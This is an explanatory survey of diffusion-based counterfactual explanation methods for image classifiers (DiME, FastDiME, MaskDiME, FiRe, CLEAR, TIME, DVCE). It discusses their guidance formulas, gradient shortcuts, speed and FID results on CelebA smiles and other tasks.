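# Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers made with diffusion models: choosing concepts, restricting regions and keeping changes small

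## What a counterfactual image is and how a diffusion model makes one

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is an edited copy of an image that the classifier assigns to a different class. Comparing the two images gives some idea of what the decision depended on. For example, if a neural network labels a photograph of a face "not smiling", a counterfactual image would show the same person in the same pose and light, but with the corners of the mouth turned up, and the network would label it "smiling". If only the mouth has changed, that change was enough to change the label. If lipstick and earrings have also appeared, the network may be responding to things that merely accompany smiles in its training photographs.

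Research on counterfactual images often uses smiling faces as an example. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) takes its faces from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. The trained classifier it sets out to explain is DenseNet121, an ordinary image-recognition network. Smiles in CelebA tend to appear with high cheekbones and open mouths, but also with lipstick, heavy make-up and earrings, so it is unclear which of these a "smile" classifier has learned to use.

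### The problem in symbols

The idea of a counterfactual explanation comes from work on automated decisions about people. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted an explanation that a refused loan applicant could use without knowing how the software works. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of which variables would have needed different values, and what those values are, to change the score with everything else held constant. Ideally, the values change as little as possible. They call the result the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy.

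For images, call the original x, the explained classifier f and the target class y′. The counterfactual image x′ is then the solution of

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ M

where d is some measure of distance between images and M is the set of realistic images, which the literature usually calls the data manifold. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the problem in essentially this way. Hard constraints are awkward for gradient-based search, so in practice most methods start from the penalty form that Wachter and colleagues gave:

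minimise λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is a numerical score, y′ is the wanted score, and λ sets how heavily missing the target is penalized relative to moving away from the original. Suppose the score is the value of one pixel that starts at 0, the wanted score is 1, and the distance is the square of the change. The minimum lies at λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.9 for λ = 9 and 0.99 for λ = 99. With a small λ, the search stops well short of the wanted score, because going further would add more to the distance penalty than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem, raise λ and solve it again until the score is close enough. They also restart from several random points, since such searches get stuck, and suggest offering the different answers as a set.

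If the smallest change that flips a decision includes a certain feature, the decision depended on that feature, but a feature that stayed the same may still have mattered. Wachter and colleagues found an example in a network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Its counterfactuals altered the race of black students but not of white students, although race was an input for both. Similarly, if earrings stay unchanged in a smiling counterfactual, this does not prove that the classifier ignores earrings.

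The law-school example also showed a problem with the penalty form, which has no term for M. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned invalid values such as 0.3 and −1.0. With only three input variables, this was easy to fix. Wachter and colleagues forced the value to 0 or 1 and kept the closer solution. Nobody can write such a rule for the tens of thousands of pixel values in a photograph.

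### Validity, closeness and realism

The optimisation problem has three requirements. Validity means that the explained classifier assigns the new image to the target class. Closeness means that the new image differs from the original as little as possible, under the chosen distance measure. Realism means that the new image, including the part that changed, could have come from the same source as ordinary photographs. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) calls these validity, proximity and plausibility. Jeanneret and colleagues add diversity, the ability to produce several different counterfactuals for one image, since there may be more than one reason for a classifier's decision.

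An image can easily meet any two of the three requirements (validity, closeness and realism) without explaining anything. The original photograph is realistic and as close as possible, but its label has not changed. A photograph of a different person smiling is valid and realistic, but the viewer cannot tell which of the many differences between the two people changed the label. An image can also be valid and close without being realistic, and this case has caused most of the field's problems.

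A counterfactual image adds information to the more common kind of visual explanation, the saliency map, which scores how much each image location influenced the classifier's output. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple method for making a saliency map, which takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel and keeps only its absolute value. The resulting map doesn't show whether a pixel should become lighter or darker. For the unsmiling face, such a map might highlight the area around the mouth, which would be equally consistent with a classifier that responds to the curve of the lips, to visible teeth or to lipstick.

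Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, make the same point with seabirds. When a network identifies a bird as a crested auklet, a saliency map might highlight its crown, slender neck and coloured beak. Most of these parts don't explain why the network did not answer "red-faced cormorant", because the cormorant shares many of them. The counterfactual singles out the beak, because the network would have answered "red-faced cormorant" if the bird had a beak like the cormorant's. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), a later work on counterfactuals of this kind, states more generally that no method of attributing a decision to image regions can show how the image should change for a different outcome.

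 In short, attribution answers "where" and leaves "what instead" open.

The gap matters most when several possible explanations share one location. Oueslati and colleagues give the example of a brain scan in which a classifier finds a tumour, and a doctor wants to know whether the region's shape, size or texture led to the diagnosis. Bender and colleagues add that attribution may be unable to show some changes, such as a shift in colour or image quality. They treat the two kinds of explanation as complementary, which seems right, since a counterfactual image shows only one of the ways across the decision boundary.

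### Why an adversarial example explains nothing

An adversarial example is an image altered so that the classifier's answer changes although a person sees no meaningful difference. The classic recipe, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount η in whichever direction lowers the loss L for the target class:

x′ = x − η · sign(∇ L(f(x), y′))

This can work because an image contains so many values. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152. Shifting one value by 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1 changes it by little more than one of the usual 256 brightness levels. If each such shift raises the target-class score by only 0.0001 and the effects add up, shifting every value raises the score by almost 5, which is enough to overturn many decisions.

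The result is valid and very close to the original. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". But a viewer comparing the two images sees the same unsmiling face twice and learns only that the classifier is fragile. The new image looks like a photograph, but it is unrealistic in a way the eye cannot detect, because its pixel values form a pattern that real photographs do not have. Wachter and colleagues described such images as lying slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded in 2017 that counterfactuals could not reliably explain image classifiers until researchers had better ways of characterising that space.

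Researchers use generative models to address this problem, but the models solve only part of it. Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's output can also vary erratically from one realistic image to the next, so even an edit that stays within M may flip the label for reasons that do not generalize.

Before diffusion models, some researchers, such as Goyal and colleagues, kept edits realistic by swapping in patches from a real photograph of the target class. Others edited the compressed code of a generative adversarial network (GAN, a generator trained against a second network) or of an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and rebuilds them). Oueslati and colleagues note that GANs are often unstable to train and that variational autoencoders, a common type, tend to produce blurry images.

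### Adding noise and predicting it

A diffusion model learns to undo gradual corruption. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which most counterfactual methods build. It mixes a clean image x₀ with random Gaussian noise ε in proportions that depend on a step number t:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The cumulative signal factor aₜ starts near 1 and falls towards 0. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, it shrinks by between 0.01% and 2% at each of 1,000 steps. It is about 0.08 by step 500 and 0.00004 at the end, when almost nothing of the image remains. The formula gives the noisy image at any step directly, without adding the noise one step at a time.

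Training is simple. The computer draws an image, a step number and some noise, mixes them, and gives the network the noisy image and the step number. The network predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the noise that actually went in. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) stresses that the prediction covers all the noise accumulated since the clean image, not just the latest addition. That is why one can turn the formula round and obtain a clean-image estimate from any noisy state, with ε̂ standing for the predicted noise:

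x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 1.0, the noise value is 0.5 and the cumulative signal factor is 0.64. The square roots of 0.64 and 1 − 0.64 are 0.8 and 0.6, so the noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the network predicts a noise of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the clean estimate is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 1.075, an error of 0.075. The same mistake causes a larger error when the image is noisier, so the clean-image estimate is rough early in denoising. With a signal factor of 0.08, a noise prediction that is off by 0.1 puts the clean estimate off by about 0.34.

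For this reason a sampler takes only a small step towards the estimate, adds a little fresh noise, predicts again, and repeats until no noise is left. Ho and colleagues observed that the large features of a picture appear first and the details last.

### Steering towards a class

Without further instruction the model turns noise into some plausible face, smiling or not. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered it with classifier guidance, which rests on Bayes' rule in gradient form:

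∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The left side is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more typical of class y. On the right, ∇ log p(xₜ) is the direction towards more typical images of any class. The diffusion model already supplies it, because its noise prediction approximates this gradient multiplied by −√(1 − aₜ). A classifier supplies ∇ log p(y | xₜ), the direction that makes class y more probable. Putting the pieces together gives a corrected noise prediction, with a guidance scale s for the strength of the push:

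ε̂ guided = ε̂ − s · √(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

In the worked example, suppose the classifier's gradient at the pixel is 0.1. With s = 1, the noise prediction drops from 0.4 to 0.34 and the clean estimate rises from 1.075 to 1.12. With s = 5, the clean estimate rises to 1.3. The diffusion model then continues from the shifted state, and its later predictions move the image back towards looking like a photograph.

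Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images for this purpose. An explained classifier has usually seen only clean ones, and its gradient on a half-noised face is unreliable. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, raised a related worry: following a classifier's gradient can itself amount to an adversarial attack on that classifier. Their alternative does without one. They train a single diffusion network with class labels but drop the label at random, so that the network learns to predict noise both with and without it. Sampling then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions by a weight w:

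ε̂ guided = (1 + w) · ε̂ with label − w · ε̂ without label

If the prediction is 0.3 with the label "smiling" and 0.4 without it, a weight of 2 gives 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.1. The difference between the two predictions acts as an implicit classifier within the diffusion model.

This is convenient for making pictures, but it has a drawback for explaining a classifier, because the explained classifier appears nowhere in the formula. A face edited this way reflects what the diffusion model has learned about smiles, and the explained classifier may respond to something else. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps the explained classifier's gradient and uses the implicit classifier only to filter it.

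Farid and colleagues also use latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) developed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce the computation that diffusion requires. Most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that nobody notices, and a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of them. Rombach and colleagues first train an encoder that compresses the image and a decoder that restores it, then run the diffusion on the compressed code. Reducing each side by a factor of 8, for instance, turns a grid of 256 by 256 positions into one of 32 by 32. The classifier being explained still needs pixels, so Farid and colleagues decode the clean estimate at each step, apply the classifier to the decoded picture and carry the gradient back to the code. When they ran a gradient search directly on the autoencoder's code, without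 diffusion, the changes were imperceptible, which shows that compression alone does not prevent adversarial edits.

### Partly noising a photograph and denoising it again

Generation normally begins with pure noise, whereas a counterfactual has to begin with a particular photograph. The way round this comes from image editing. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, turned rough coloured strokes into realistic pictures by adding a moderate amount of noise to the strokes and denoising from there. The counterfactual version of the recipe adds guidance:

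1. Choose a starting step and noise the original photograph up to it with the forward formula.
2. Denoise step by step, shifting each step towards the target class and, in many methods, also towards the original image.
3. Show the finished picture to the explained classifier. If the label has not changed, strengthen the guidance and start again.

Jeanneret and colleagues' method, DiME, starts at step 60 of 200 and tries weights of 8, 10 and 15 on the classification term until one succeeds, much as Wachter and colleagues raise λ. The guidance uses almost the same penalty form, a classification loss plus a loss for departing from the original, while the diffusion model keeps the image realistic. On a small set of validation images, noising and denoising without guidance changed the classifier's label for 8.6% of the images, and the full method changed it for 97.9%, so guidance accounts for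 nearly all the flips.

The starting step determines how much of the image can change. Ho and colleagues found that a slightly noised image preserves everything but fine detail, while a heavily noised one preserves only large-scale features. Meng and colleagues found that adding more noise to pictures made from strokes made the results more realistic but less faithful to the input. On a noise scale where 0 returns the input and 1 produces a random picture, values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs. They also proved that, assuming the network's outputs stay bounded, the distance between input and output is very likely to stay under a limit that rises with the amount of noise.

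In a counterfactual, noise gives the model room to edit the photograph. Meng and colleagues used it to make images more realistic, but a photograph already is. If there is too little noise, the closed mouth remains plainly visible and the model can do little more than retouch the skin. Too much noise makes a smile easy to add, but the hairstyle or even the person may change as well. Even DiME's moderate setting slightly altered the shapes of pendants and hands. A viewer might mistake a changed pendant for part of the explanation when the model had only failed to reconstruct it.

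Zeng and colleagues argue that the same conflict occurs within every denoising run. Edits at the early, noisy steps spread into irrelevant regions, and the late steps may leave too little freedom for the change that the target class requires. Their method adds noise to the photograph up to one intermediate level and keeps it there instead of stepping down through lower levels. It refines the image repeatedly, predicting a clean image each time, until the probability that the classifier being explained assigns to the target class passes a threshold.

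## Getting guidance from a classifier while the image is still noisy

Classifier guidance needs a gradient at every denoising step, but the image is still partly noise at most of those steps, and the classifier being explained was trained on clean photographs. Retraining it on noisy images, following Dhariwal and Nichol, does not solve this, because the retrained network may reach its decisions differently. *DocVCE* (2025), which applies guided diffusion to document images, also starts from the constraint that a standard classifier supplies gradients only for clean images.

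Jeanneret and colleagues tested this by applying their smile classifier directly to the noisy images and following its gradient. The flip rate, the share of finished images that the classifier assigns to the target class, was only 19.7%, compared with 8.6% without guidance. Computing the gradient on the original photograph and reusing it at every step raised the flip rate to 70.0%, but this gradient does not account for edits already made, and the images were less realistic. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) was about 99, compared with 50 for DiME. FID measures the distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images, so a lower value here means that the edited images look more like the real ones.

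DiME and its successors all give the classifier a clean image that corresponds to the current noisy one, compute the gradient at the clean image, and use that gradient to guide the noisy image. They differ mainly in how they obtain the clean image.

### Denoising fully at every step

DiME obtains it by running the diffusion model to the end, over and over:

1. Noise the photograph up to step 60 of 200. For the first gradient, use the original photograph as the clean picture.
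2. Compute the loss on the clean picture, and the gradient of that loss with respect to its pixels.
3. Convert this into a gradient for the noisy image and use it to shift one denoising step.
4. From the new, slightly less noisy image, run the diffusion model without guidance until no noise is left. This gives the next clean picture.
5. Return to step 2, and continue until the guided image itself is free of noise.

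Writing x̃ for the clean picture, xₜ for the noisy image, x for the original and y′ for the target class, the loss is

L = λc · L_class(x̃, y′) + λp · L_perc(x̃, x) + λ₁ · ‖xₜ − x‖₁

The classification term L_class falls as the explained classifier gives the target class a higher probability. The perceptual term L_perc compares the two pictures through the internal features of a separate, pretrained recognition network, so a changed nose raises it more than a slight change in brightness does. The L1 distance adds up the absolute pixel differences. Jeanneret and colleagues set the perceptual weight to 30 and the L1 weight to only 0.05, to avoid harming image quality. DiME raises the classification weight λc after a failed attempt.

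Carrying the gradient back is the awkward part. The clean picture comes out of up to 59 passes through the diffusion network, and exact back-propagation would have to keep the intermediate results of all of them in memory. Jeanneret and colleagues use the noising formula instead. In that formula, the clean pixel rises by 1/√aₜ units when the noisy pixel rises by one unit and the noise stays fixed. The gradient rule for the classification and perceptual terms follows from this:

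gradient at xₜ = (1/√aₜ) × gradient at x̃

With a signal factor of 0.64, a gradient of 0.1 at a clean pixel becomes 0.125 at the noisy one. The rule is an approximation because it treats every pixel separately, whereas a real denoiser uses the whole face to predict a pixel near the mouth. Jeanneret and colleagues defend it by arguing that training makes the denoising process mirror the noising process.

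The sampler then draws the next image from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ − Σ · ∇L and variance Σ, where μ and Σ are the diffusion model's own mean and variance for that step. The same classifier gradient therefore shifts the mean more at steps where the variance is larger.

The inner runs also add randomness, since a second run from the same noisy face would produce a slightly different clean face and a different gradient. Averaging the gradients from several runs would be more accurate, but DiME uses one run per step and relies on the errors cancelling out over the 60 steps. Jeanneret and colleagues consider the remaining randomness an advantage because repeated attempts produce varied counterfactuals.

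The drawback is computing time. The 60 guided steps take 60 passes through the network, and the inner runs add 59 + 58 + … + 1 = 1,770, for a total of 1,830. Starting at step T takes T(T + 1)/2 passes, so computing time grows with the square of the number of steps. Starting at step 120 would take 7,260 passes, about four times as many. If the first classification weight fails, the whole procedure runs again.

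### Estimating the clean picture in one step

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) removed DiME's inner runs in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. Their method, FastDiME, computes the classification and perceptual losses on the clean-image estimate that any diffusion model can produce from a single noise prediction. It otherwise keeps DiME's settings for faces. The number of network passes therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. For 1,000 CelebA faces on the same graphics card, Weng and colleagues timed DiME at 12 hours 10 minutes and FastDiME at 46 minutes, or 36 minutes without the mask that confines the edit. Both methods used the same amount of memory.

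The classifier receives a different sort of picture in FastDiME than in DiME, however. A noisy face is compatible with many clean faces. DiME's inner run picks one of them at random, while an ideal one-step estimate is the average of them all. Weng and colleagues consider the average an advantage because it fluctuates less than a random draw. In a two-dimensional toy problem, FastDiME's path to the target class was straighter than DiME's. But averaging faces with open and closed mouths gives a face with a blurred mouth, which is again a kind of image the classifier was not trained on. The gradient at the average picture also need not equal the average of the gradients at the individual pictures. Weng and colleagues found that the early estimates were blurry, but they argue that this does little harm when the relevant feature is small and well localized. They switch on the mask only halfway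 through, when the estimates have sharpened.

DiME's crude conversion rule seems to be good enough, at least for faces. Weng and colleagues tested a more exact gradient using GMD, a technique from motion generation that also uses a one-step estimate but back-propagates through the denoising network. GMD took 1 hour 46 minutes and used more than twice the memory. With a mask added, it flipped 88.1% of smile labels, while FastDiME with the same mask settings flipped 99.7%.

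How much quality the one-step estimate costs is harder to say, because two groups report very different results. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, built their own version of DiME with a one-step estimate and added its other parts one at a time. On the CelebA smile task they report:

| Variant | FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| DiME, full inner runs | 3.17 | 97.2% |
| One-step estimate, no rescaling, no mask | 95.76 | 55.2% |
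| One-step estimate, gradient multiplied by 8, no mask | 15.94 | 100% |
| One-step estimate, gradient multiplied by 8, adaptive masks | 0.71 | 100% |

The shortcut fails on its own (second row), but multiplying the gradient by 8 restores the flips. The stronger gradient also causes visible artefacts, and the masks remove most of them by keeping that gradient away from the rest of the face.

Weng and colleagues had also run FastDiME without its mask on 4,000 CelebA faces, with a flip rate of 99.8% and an FID of 10.27. Even that FID probably overstates the damage, since FID depends heavily on the number of images. The masked version scored 8.19 on the same faces but 4.18 in the main test. Both groups started at step 60 of 200 and used the same loss weights. Guo and colleagues apply the L1 term to the clean estimate, while Weng and colleagues apply it to the noisy image, but with a weight of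 0.05 this difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of 45 percentage points. The row with 95.76 therefore describes one implementation, and quoting it as FastDiME's score would be a mistake. The safer conclusion is that a one-step estimate can work without a mask on faces, but the result is sensitive to the strength of the gradient.

Because of that sensitivity, a new kind of image will presumably need a new multiplier. Guo and colleagues chose theirs by looking at sample pictures: 8 for CelebA, 10 for CelebA-HQ (a higher-resolution set of faces), 14 for street scenes and 6.5 for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and animals. In return for this tuning, MaskDiME needs fewer repeat attempts with higher classification weights, and it ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME.

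Faces are also an easy case. Guo and colleagues cite flip rates of 0% for DiME and 14% to 20% for FastDiME on ImageNet tasks that included turning a sorrel horse into a zebra and a cougar into a cheetah. MaskDiME reached 99.7% or more on the same tasks. DiME gets its clean images from full denoising runs, so blurry estimates cannot be the only cause of the low flip rates.

### Staying at one noise level

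FiRe, Zeng and colleagues' method, holds the image at one intermediate noise level and also uses a different generator, a Pixel Mean Flow, which is trained to turn a noisy image into a clean one in a single pass. An ordinary diffusion network is trained to predict noise, and its one-step estimate of the clean image is a by-product.

FiRe mixes image and noise in a straight line, as (1 − t) · x + t · ε with t = 0.4. A pixel with a clean value of 1.0 and a noise value of 0.5 thus becomes 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The method then repeats the following loop up to 15 times:

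1. Find the region of the current clean picture to which the explained classifier is most sensitive, and build the edit masks from it.
2. Compute a loss on the clean picture. The classification term has weight 1.0, a perceptual term 0.20, and a term that suppresses small local artefacts 0.01.
3. Back-propagate the loss to the noisy image, through the generator itself.
4. Change the noisy image along the negative gradient inside the mask, and reset it to its starting values outside.
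5. Let the generator predict a new clean picture from the changed noisy image, and put the original photograph back outside the mask.
6. Stop if the target class has become probable enough.

Step 3 is the exact calculation that DiME had to avoid. It is feasible here because predicting the clean image from the noisy one takes only one network pass.

The step size also changes as the loop proceeds. After a small first move, it is

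η · k/(K − 1) · (P − p)/P

where η is the base step of 0.02, k the number of updates already made, K the maximum of 15, p the current probability of the target class and P the probability at which the loop stops, 0.85. Halfway through, with k = 7 and p = 0.34, the step is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.006. A face that stays stubbornly "not smiling" receives stronger and stronger pushes, while one that is close to the threshold receives hardly any.

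On the CelebA smile task, FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each. It was roughly three times as fast as MaskDiME on the same hardware and used about an eighth of the arithmetic. FiRe's FID was 0.69, and MaskDiME's was 0.71 when Zeng and colleagues reran it for the timing, so FiRe's images are hardly more realistic.

In an ablation on CelebA-HQ smiles, applying the guidance once flipped only 41.6% of the labels, so a good clean picture is not enough without repeated updates. Fifteen updates along an ordinary denoising path, where the noise falls at each step, flipped 90.3% with an FID of 31.5, and many of the changes were in the hair and background. Fifteen updates at a fixed noise level flipped 95.2% with an FID of 19.1. Adding FiRe's masks lowered the FID to 4.0 and raised the flip rate to 99.9%. The masks improved the FID more than the fixed noise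 level did.

FiRe's generator has to be trained for each dataset, and the speed figures leave out this time. Training on four graphics processors took 20.4 hours for CelebA, 12.0 for CelebA-HQ and 8.5 for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. MaskDiME can reuse diffusion models that are already trained. FiRe saves about 13 minutes per 1,000 faces compared with MaskDiME, so on CelebA it would have to explain roughly 95,000 faces to make up for its training time.

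### Using a ready-made flow model

The same group has since found a way to avoid the training. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, work on a compressed code of the image and use public flow-matching models. Such a model predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which a noisy code should move to become a clean one. CLEAR starts at time 0.6 on a scale where 0 is pure noise and 1 is a clean code, and takes 20 small steps. At each step it estimates the clean code by following the current velocity v to the end:

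clean estimate = z + (1 − t) · v

For a code value z of 0.8, a velocity of 0.5 and a time of 0.6, the estimate is 0.8 + (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 1.0. CLEAR then decodes the estimate, passes the result to the classifier and backpropagates the gradient to the code, as Farid and colleagues do.

The flow model outputs a velocity directly, so CLEAR can compare the velocity's direction with that of the classifier's push. When the two oppose each other, CLEAR splits the push into a part along the velocity and a part at right angles to it. It keeps the part at right angles and weakens the opposing part in proportion to the conflict. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is −0.1, CLEAR reduces the opposing part by 20%, and at −0.5 or below it removes that part entirely. CLEAR also caps the size of the whole push at the size of the velocity.

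Most conflicts are mild, and CLEAR kept between 83% and 89% of the opposing part across five tasks. The adjustment still made a difference on CelebA-HQ smiles, where keeping the opposing part in full gave an FID of 4.47 and a flip rate of 99.7%, removing it gave 3.66 and 95.6%, and the graded version gave 2.18 and 99.6%. Zeng and colleagues ran these ablations only on the smile task. Lowering the maximum guidance strength from 8 to 4 cut the flip rate to 93.5%, so CLEAR's settings also need care.

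CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME on faces of 256 by 256 pixels. Zeng and colleagues did not test CLEAR against FiRe, but both papers follow the same evaluation protocol on CelebA-HQ, where FiRe has the lower FID for smiles (1.98 against 2.18) and for age (3.02 against 4.11). FiRe was three times as fast as MaskDiME, but on smaller images, so its speed is not strictly comparable with CLEAR's. The two appear to be of the same order of magnitude.

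### Choosing a method, with or without gradients

All the methods described so far need the gradients of the explained classifier, and so its architecture and weights. The choice between them depends mostly on which generators exist for the kind of image being explained. For faces or common objects, CLEAR and MaskDiME work with models that anyone can download, so there is little reason to spend computation on DiME's inner runs. For a specialized domain, there may be no model to download. Weng and colleagues had to train their own diffusion models for chest X-rays and skin lesions. In that situation, FiRe's training no longer adds time compared with the alternatives, since they would also need a trained generator. Memory can also decide the choice, and FastDiME ran in about 1.6 gigabytes on faces of 128 by 128 pixels.

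Sometimes only the classifier's outputs are available, for instance because a company offers the classifier as an online service or a hospital fears that gradients could leak patient data. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie designed TIME for this case (*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, 2024). TIME uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates pictures from text, and teaches it new words without changing the model itself.

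The first new word stands for the dataset as a whole. The computer searches for a numerical code for this word that helps Stable Diffusion predict the noise in the training photographs. Next comes one word per class. For "smiling", the search uses only photographs that the explained classifier has labelled "smiling", whatever their true label. To explain a decision, TIME noises the photograph part of the way by an invertible procedure, with the word for the current class in the prompt, and then denoises it with the word for the target class. The noise prediction during denoising is

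ε̂ guided = (1 + w) · ε̂ with target word − w · ε̂ with current word

This is the classifier-free formula, except that the prediction for the current class replaces the prediction without a label. The image therefore moves away from "not smiling" as well as towards "smiling". On 1,000 validation faces, this substitution raised the flip rate from 75.9% to 92.9%, but the faces became less similar to the originals. If the classifier's label has not changed at the end, TIME repeats the process with more noise or a larger w.

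Learning the words takes hours, but generation needs no gradients. Jeanneret and colleagues measured 45 seconds per image for TIME, compared with 163 for DiME. On CelebA-HQ smiles, TIME flipped 97.1% of the labels with an FID of 11.0, compared with 97.0% and 18.1 for DiME. For age, TIME's flip rate fell to 89.9%, and a face-recognition network matched only 79.3% of the edited faces to the original person, compared with 95.0% for DiME.

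TIME images also explain less about the classifier because the method doesn't use its gradients. The word for "smiling" captures whatever the photographs in that class have in common, which may include lipstick even if lipstick doesn't affect the classifier's output. A changed label then shows that something in the edit was enough to change it, but the classifier's only role in choosing the edit was to sort the photographs and check the result.

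This becomes a serious problem in crowded scenes. On street photographs, TIME flipped 81.8% of the decisions made by a classifier that determines whether a car should stop or move forward. But it altered most of the picture, and its FID was 51.5, compared with 7.9 for DiME. Jeanneret and colleagues still found some of the images informative. In one, the red lights disappeared and motion blur appeared, and the decision changed from stop to go.

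## Preventing changes that fool the classifier without showing anything

TIME does not use the classifier's gradient, so it cannot pick up the invisible patterns that following a gradient often introduces. Methods that use the gradient need protection against these patterns, even if they compute it on a clean image. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) guided a diffusion model with the gradient of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, computed on an estimate of the clean image. In one example, the classifier labelled an edited photograph of a ladybird as a weevil with 99% confidence, although the edit had changed hardly anything visible.

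### Why an ordinary gradient favours noise

Training teaches a classifier to label photographs correctly, but does little to control how its score changes in the thousands of directions in which photographs never vary. Suppose a smile classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 49,152 values in a small face image. The 1,000 values around the mouth each have a weight of 0.001. The weights of the other 48,152 are half as large and form a faint pattern across the picture. A gradient step changes each value in proportion to its weight, so its contribution to the score is proportional to its squared weight. The mouth contributes 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001 and the pattern 48,152 × 0.0005² = 0.012. About 92% of the increase comes from the pattern, although each of its values contributes less than a value near the mouth.

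Oueslati and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", which affect the classifier but correspond to nothing a person would recognise. A robust classifier has learned to resist these features, usually by training on images altered to fool it, so its gradient has to point to larger structures, such as the shape of a beak. Explaining a robust classifier would not explain the ordinary one, however, because the two base their decisions on different features. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) point out in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that robust training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. Hospitals and other careful users may therefore not want to deploy a robust model.

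A diffusion model removes some of the noise that the classifier's gradient adds, because real photographs do not contain it. This was enough for DiME to produce visible smiles without filtering the gradient. ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is harder. The gradient also changes the image again at each denoising step, and very little denoising follows the last changes, so their noise can remain.

The simplest remedy is to average each new gradient with those from earlier steps. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) does this with an exponential moving average and reports that it narrows the gap between ordinary and robust classifiers. The experiments cover only one classifier architecture, and the results depend on the guidance scale. Averaging should help against noise that changes from step to step, but it cannot remove a pattern that raises the classifier's score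 at every step. Other methods therefore compare the gradient with an outside standard for what counts as a meaningful change.

### DVCE: projecting onto a cone

DVCE, Augustin and colleagues' method, takes its standard from a second, robust classifier. At each denoising step it computes two gradients on the clean-image estimate, v from the explained classifier and w from the robust one. All directions within 30° of v form a cone. If w lies inside the cone, DVCE follows w. Otherwise it projects w onto the cone's surface:

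projected w = ⟨u, w⟩ · u, with u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

Here w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v, and ⟨u, w⟩ is the inner product of u and w. If v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), then u = (0.87, 0.50) and the projection is (0.43, 0.25). DVCE rescales this to length 1, which gives u again. A small step in any direction within 30° of v raises the explained classifier's score for the target class, so the image can still become valid.

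DVCE also subtracts a rescaled gradient of the L1 distance to the original image, with a weight of 0.15, compared with 0.1 for the classifier term. Because both gradients have a fixed length, Augustin and colleagues could use the same weights for all their images and classifiers.

The projection is meant to clean up the explained classifier's gradient, but it may in effect replace it with the robust classifier's gradient. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and two random directions in a space of that size are typically within about 0.1° of a right angle. Farid and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients for 100 images over 100 denoising steps and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.7% of cases. The right-angle example, in which DVCE moves along 0.87 parts of the explained classifier's gradient and 0.50 parts of the robust one's, is therefore close to the normal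 situation. If the first part makes no visible difference, as in the ladybird picture, everything the viewer sees comes from the second.

Augustin and colleagues' own test of different angles fits this reading. The robust classifier's share is the sine of the angle. At 15° or less, where that share is at most 0.26, the images often lacked features of the target class. At 30° and above, all of them had such features. Augustin and colleagues chose 30° to stay close to the explained classifier, but that classifier had the most influence at the smaller angles, where the target features were often missing.

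Farid and colleagues also ran DVCE with only the robust classifier, without the model DVCE was supposed to explain. A tench still turned into an eel and a bulbul into a goldfinch, and the images looked very similar to those from the full method. They conclude that nobody can tell from a DVCE image which features the explained classifier uses. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) and *Back to the Feature* (2025) raise the same objection.

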